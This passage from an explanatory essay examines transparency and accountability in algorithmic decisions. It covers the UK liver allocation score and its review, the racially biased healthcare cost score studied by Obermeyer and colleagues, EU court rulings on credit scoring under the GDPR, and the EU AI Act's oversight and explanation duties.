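The change of year made almost no difference with the original data, but with the newer data it increased the share of first places for cancer patients sevenfold. No reviewer could have inferred this from the final rule, which was the same in every row.

The version with the highest estimated total survival, measured in patient-years, ranked a cancer patient first for only 3% of livers. The working unit rejected it because it thought the result unfair to cancer patients, and rejected two other versions for favouring them too much. It judged the models by who would get the livers rather than simply accepting the one with the highest total. The total was also uncertain, because part of the calculation came from one of the revised waiting-list models.

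The recommended version replaced the unreliable baseline curves with ones based on published survival data. This helped patients with cancer but worsened the imbalance between age groups, because cancer patients tend to be older. Compared with the real transplants that year, the number going to patients under 50 fell from 163 to 135, while the number going to those aged 60 or over rose from 213 to 252. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group would inevitably disadvantage another. That is true when livers are scarce, but the cancer formula's predictions were wrong and had to be corrected even if other patients lost out.

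NHS Blood and Transplant put new estimates into use in October 2022, almost three years after agreeing to set up the working unit. In May 2023 it set one more factor, whether a patient was in hospital, to zero. The ninety-month review also records that in September 2019 an untested change entered the liver system along with updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes, and for eight days it affected how many patients appeared in the rankings. An auditor who checked only the published formula would have missed this error.

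### The 2025 review

In April 2025, seven patient organisations responded to an official review of the scheme in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They said that the weight given to each variable was still unclear, and asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for a transparent account of it. Outside researchers had already put working code for the score online, but publishing the formula had evidently not made it clear to the people whose lives depend on it.

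The review proposed a substantial redesign. *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to a draft in September 2025, describes recommendations for a simpler score based on need, a tool that lets people calculate their own priority, and an appeals process. The new score would not use age as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support welcomed these plans but called it deeply concerning that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

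In winter 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had served on the working unit and co-written the letter to *The Lancet*.

A simpler score would be easier to check, but changing the basis from benefit to need is a moral choice as well as a technical one. The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped to gather patients' views, explains that ranking by need, by expected survival after a transplant, or by the difference between them would each put a different patient first. A readable objective lets the public argue about that choice. Under the old score, people argued about "benefit" when the calculation mostly measured something else.

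### Health costs in place of health

A similar mislabelling affected American hospitals on a larger scale. In a 2019 Science paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied a commercial score that hospitals used to select patients with complex needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million Americans a year.

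The final rule used thresholds. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctor for consideration. The score predicted, without using race, how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients.

Cost was used as a proxy for need, but it understated the needs of Black patients. At the same level of illness, they generated about $1,800 less in annual costs than White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that giving equally ill patients equal chances of selection would have raised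 the share of Black patients in the automatic enrolment group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the models predicted cost, and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the original score confirmed the bias on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of health and cost. This version reduced the measured bias by 84%.

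The readable threshold helped little in this discovery. Anyone could have confirmed that the hospital enrolled exactly the patients above the cut-off, but that check would not have revealed the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with patients' medical records, and could explain it because they knew the score predicted cost. They didn't need to interpret the model's weights. Doctors could use their own judgement about patients below the automatic threshold, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

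This fault also differs from the exaggerated forecasts that decision-focused learning can produce. The cost predictions were accurate, so an auditor who compared them with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was treating a good prediction of one quantity as a measure of another, and better training on the same target would not have corrected it.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

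In credit, one company often calculates the score and another applies the rule. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described the method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

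The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

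The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, a refused applicant could ask the lender for its reasons, but the lender wouldn't know how the agency had arrived at the score, and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The Court therefore treated the score itself as the decision, which placed the duty on the agency. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it rests on a contract or consent, the person can also ask for human intervention and contest the result. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

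This reasoning is close to the idea of a decision basis. If a bank refuses everyone below 600, the cutoff is easy to read, but the score determines almost all of the outcome. The same could be true of a solver whose inputs come from an outside company's network, although the Court has not ruled on such a system. The Court did not specify exactly how strongly a lender must rely on a score. An auditor could measure a lender's reliance by checking how often its decision would have changed if only the score had been different.

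The case also shows that a visible rule may be of little help to an applicant. She could tell that she was refused the loan because of a poor score, but this didn't help her find out whether the score was wrong. Unlike the researchers who tested the liver formula, she couldn't run SCHUFA's calculation with different data.

### What the company has to explain

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the person insufficiently creditworthy. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

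The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

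Under the ruling, a printout of the solver layer's optimisation problem, with its certificate, would probably not count as an explanation to the person affected. An explanation that stops at the solver's inputs may also leave out what the law requires. For example, "You needed a score of 600 and had 580" describes the final rule without linking the result to the person's own data. An explanation that makes this link, such as "With one missed payment instead of three, you would have scored 610", requires a counterfactual search through the scoring model.

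Neither judgment governs the liver scheme, because both came after the UK left the EU. But the web calculator Meredith used gave her roughly the kind of information the Court had in mind, which a published formula alone would not have given her.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide whether they qualify for essential public benefits and healthcare, or set priorities for emergency care. The main duties for these uses were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on them needs to check which start date is in force.

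Some of the systems most like those described here may fall outside the Act, which covers only systems that meet its definition of AI. Guidelines that the Commission published in February 2025 exclude some uses of established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, from that definition. A neural network that supplies a solver's inputs would be much harder to exclude than a traditional credit scorecard.

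Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust machines too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The liver scheme would have had difficulty meeting the authority requirement, since doctors couldn't override a patient's score when they thought it was wrong. But authority to override doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell that an input is wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the formula were no better at correcting its large mistake, and often worse.

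Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation's decision seriously affects them and is based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR will matter more in many credit cases.

Much will depend on what courts accept as a main element. If the Act had applied to the liver scheme, the health service could have accurately told a 30-year-old that the computer ranked patients by predicted benefit and that another patient's was higher. But the 30-year-old would also have needed to know that the calculation covered only five years to understand why.
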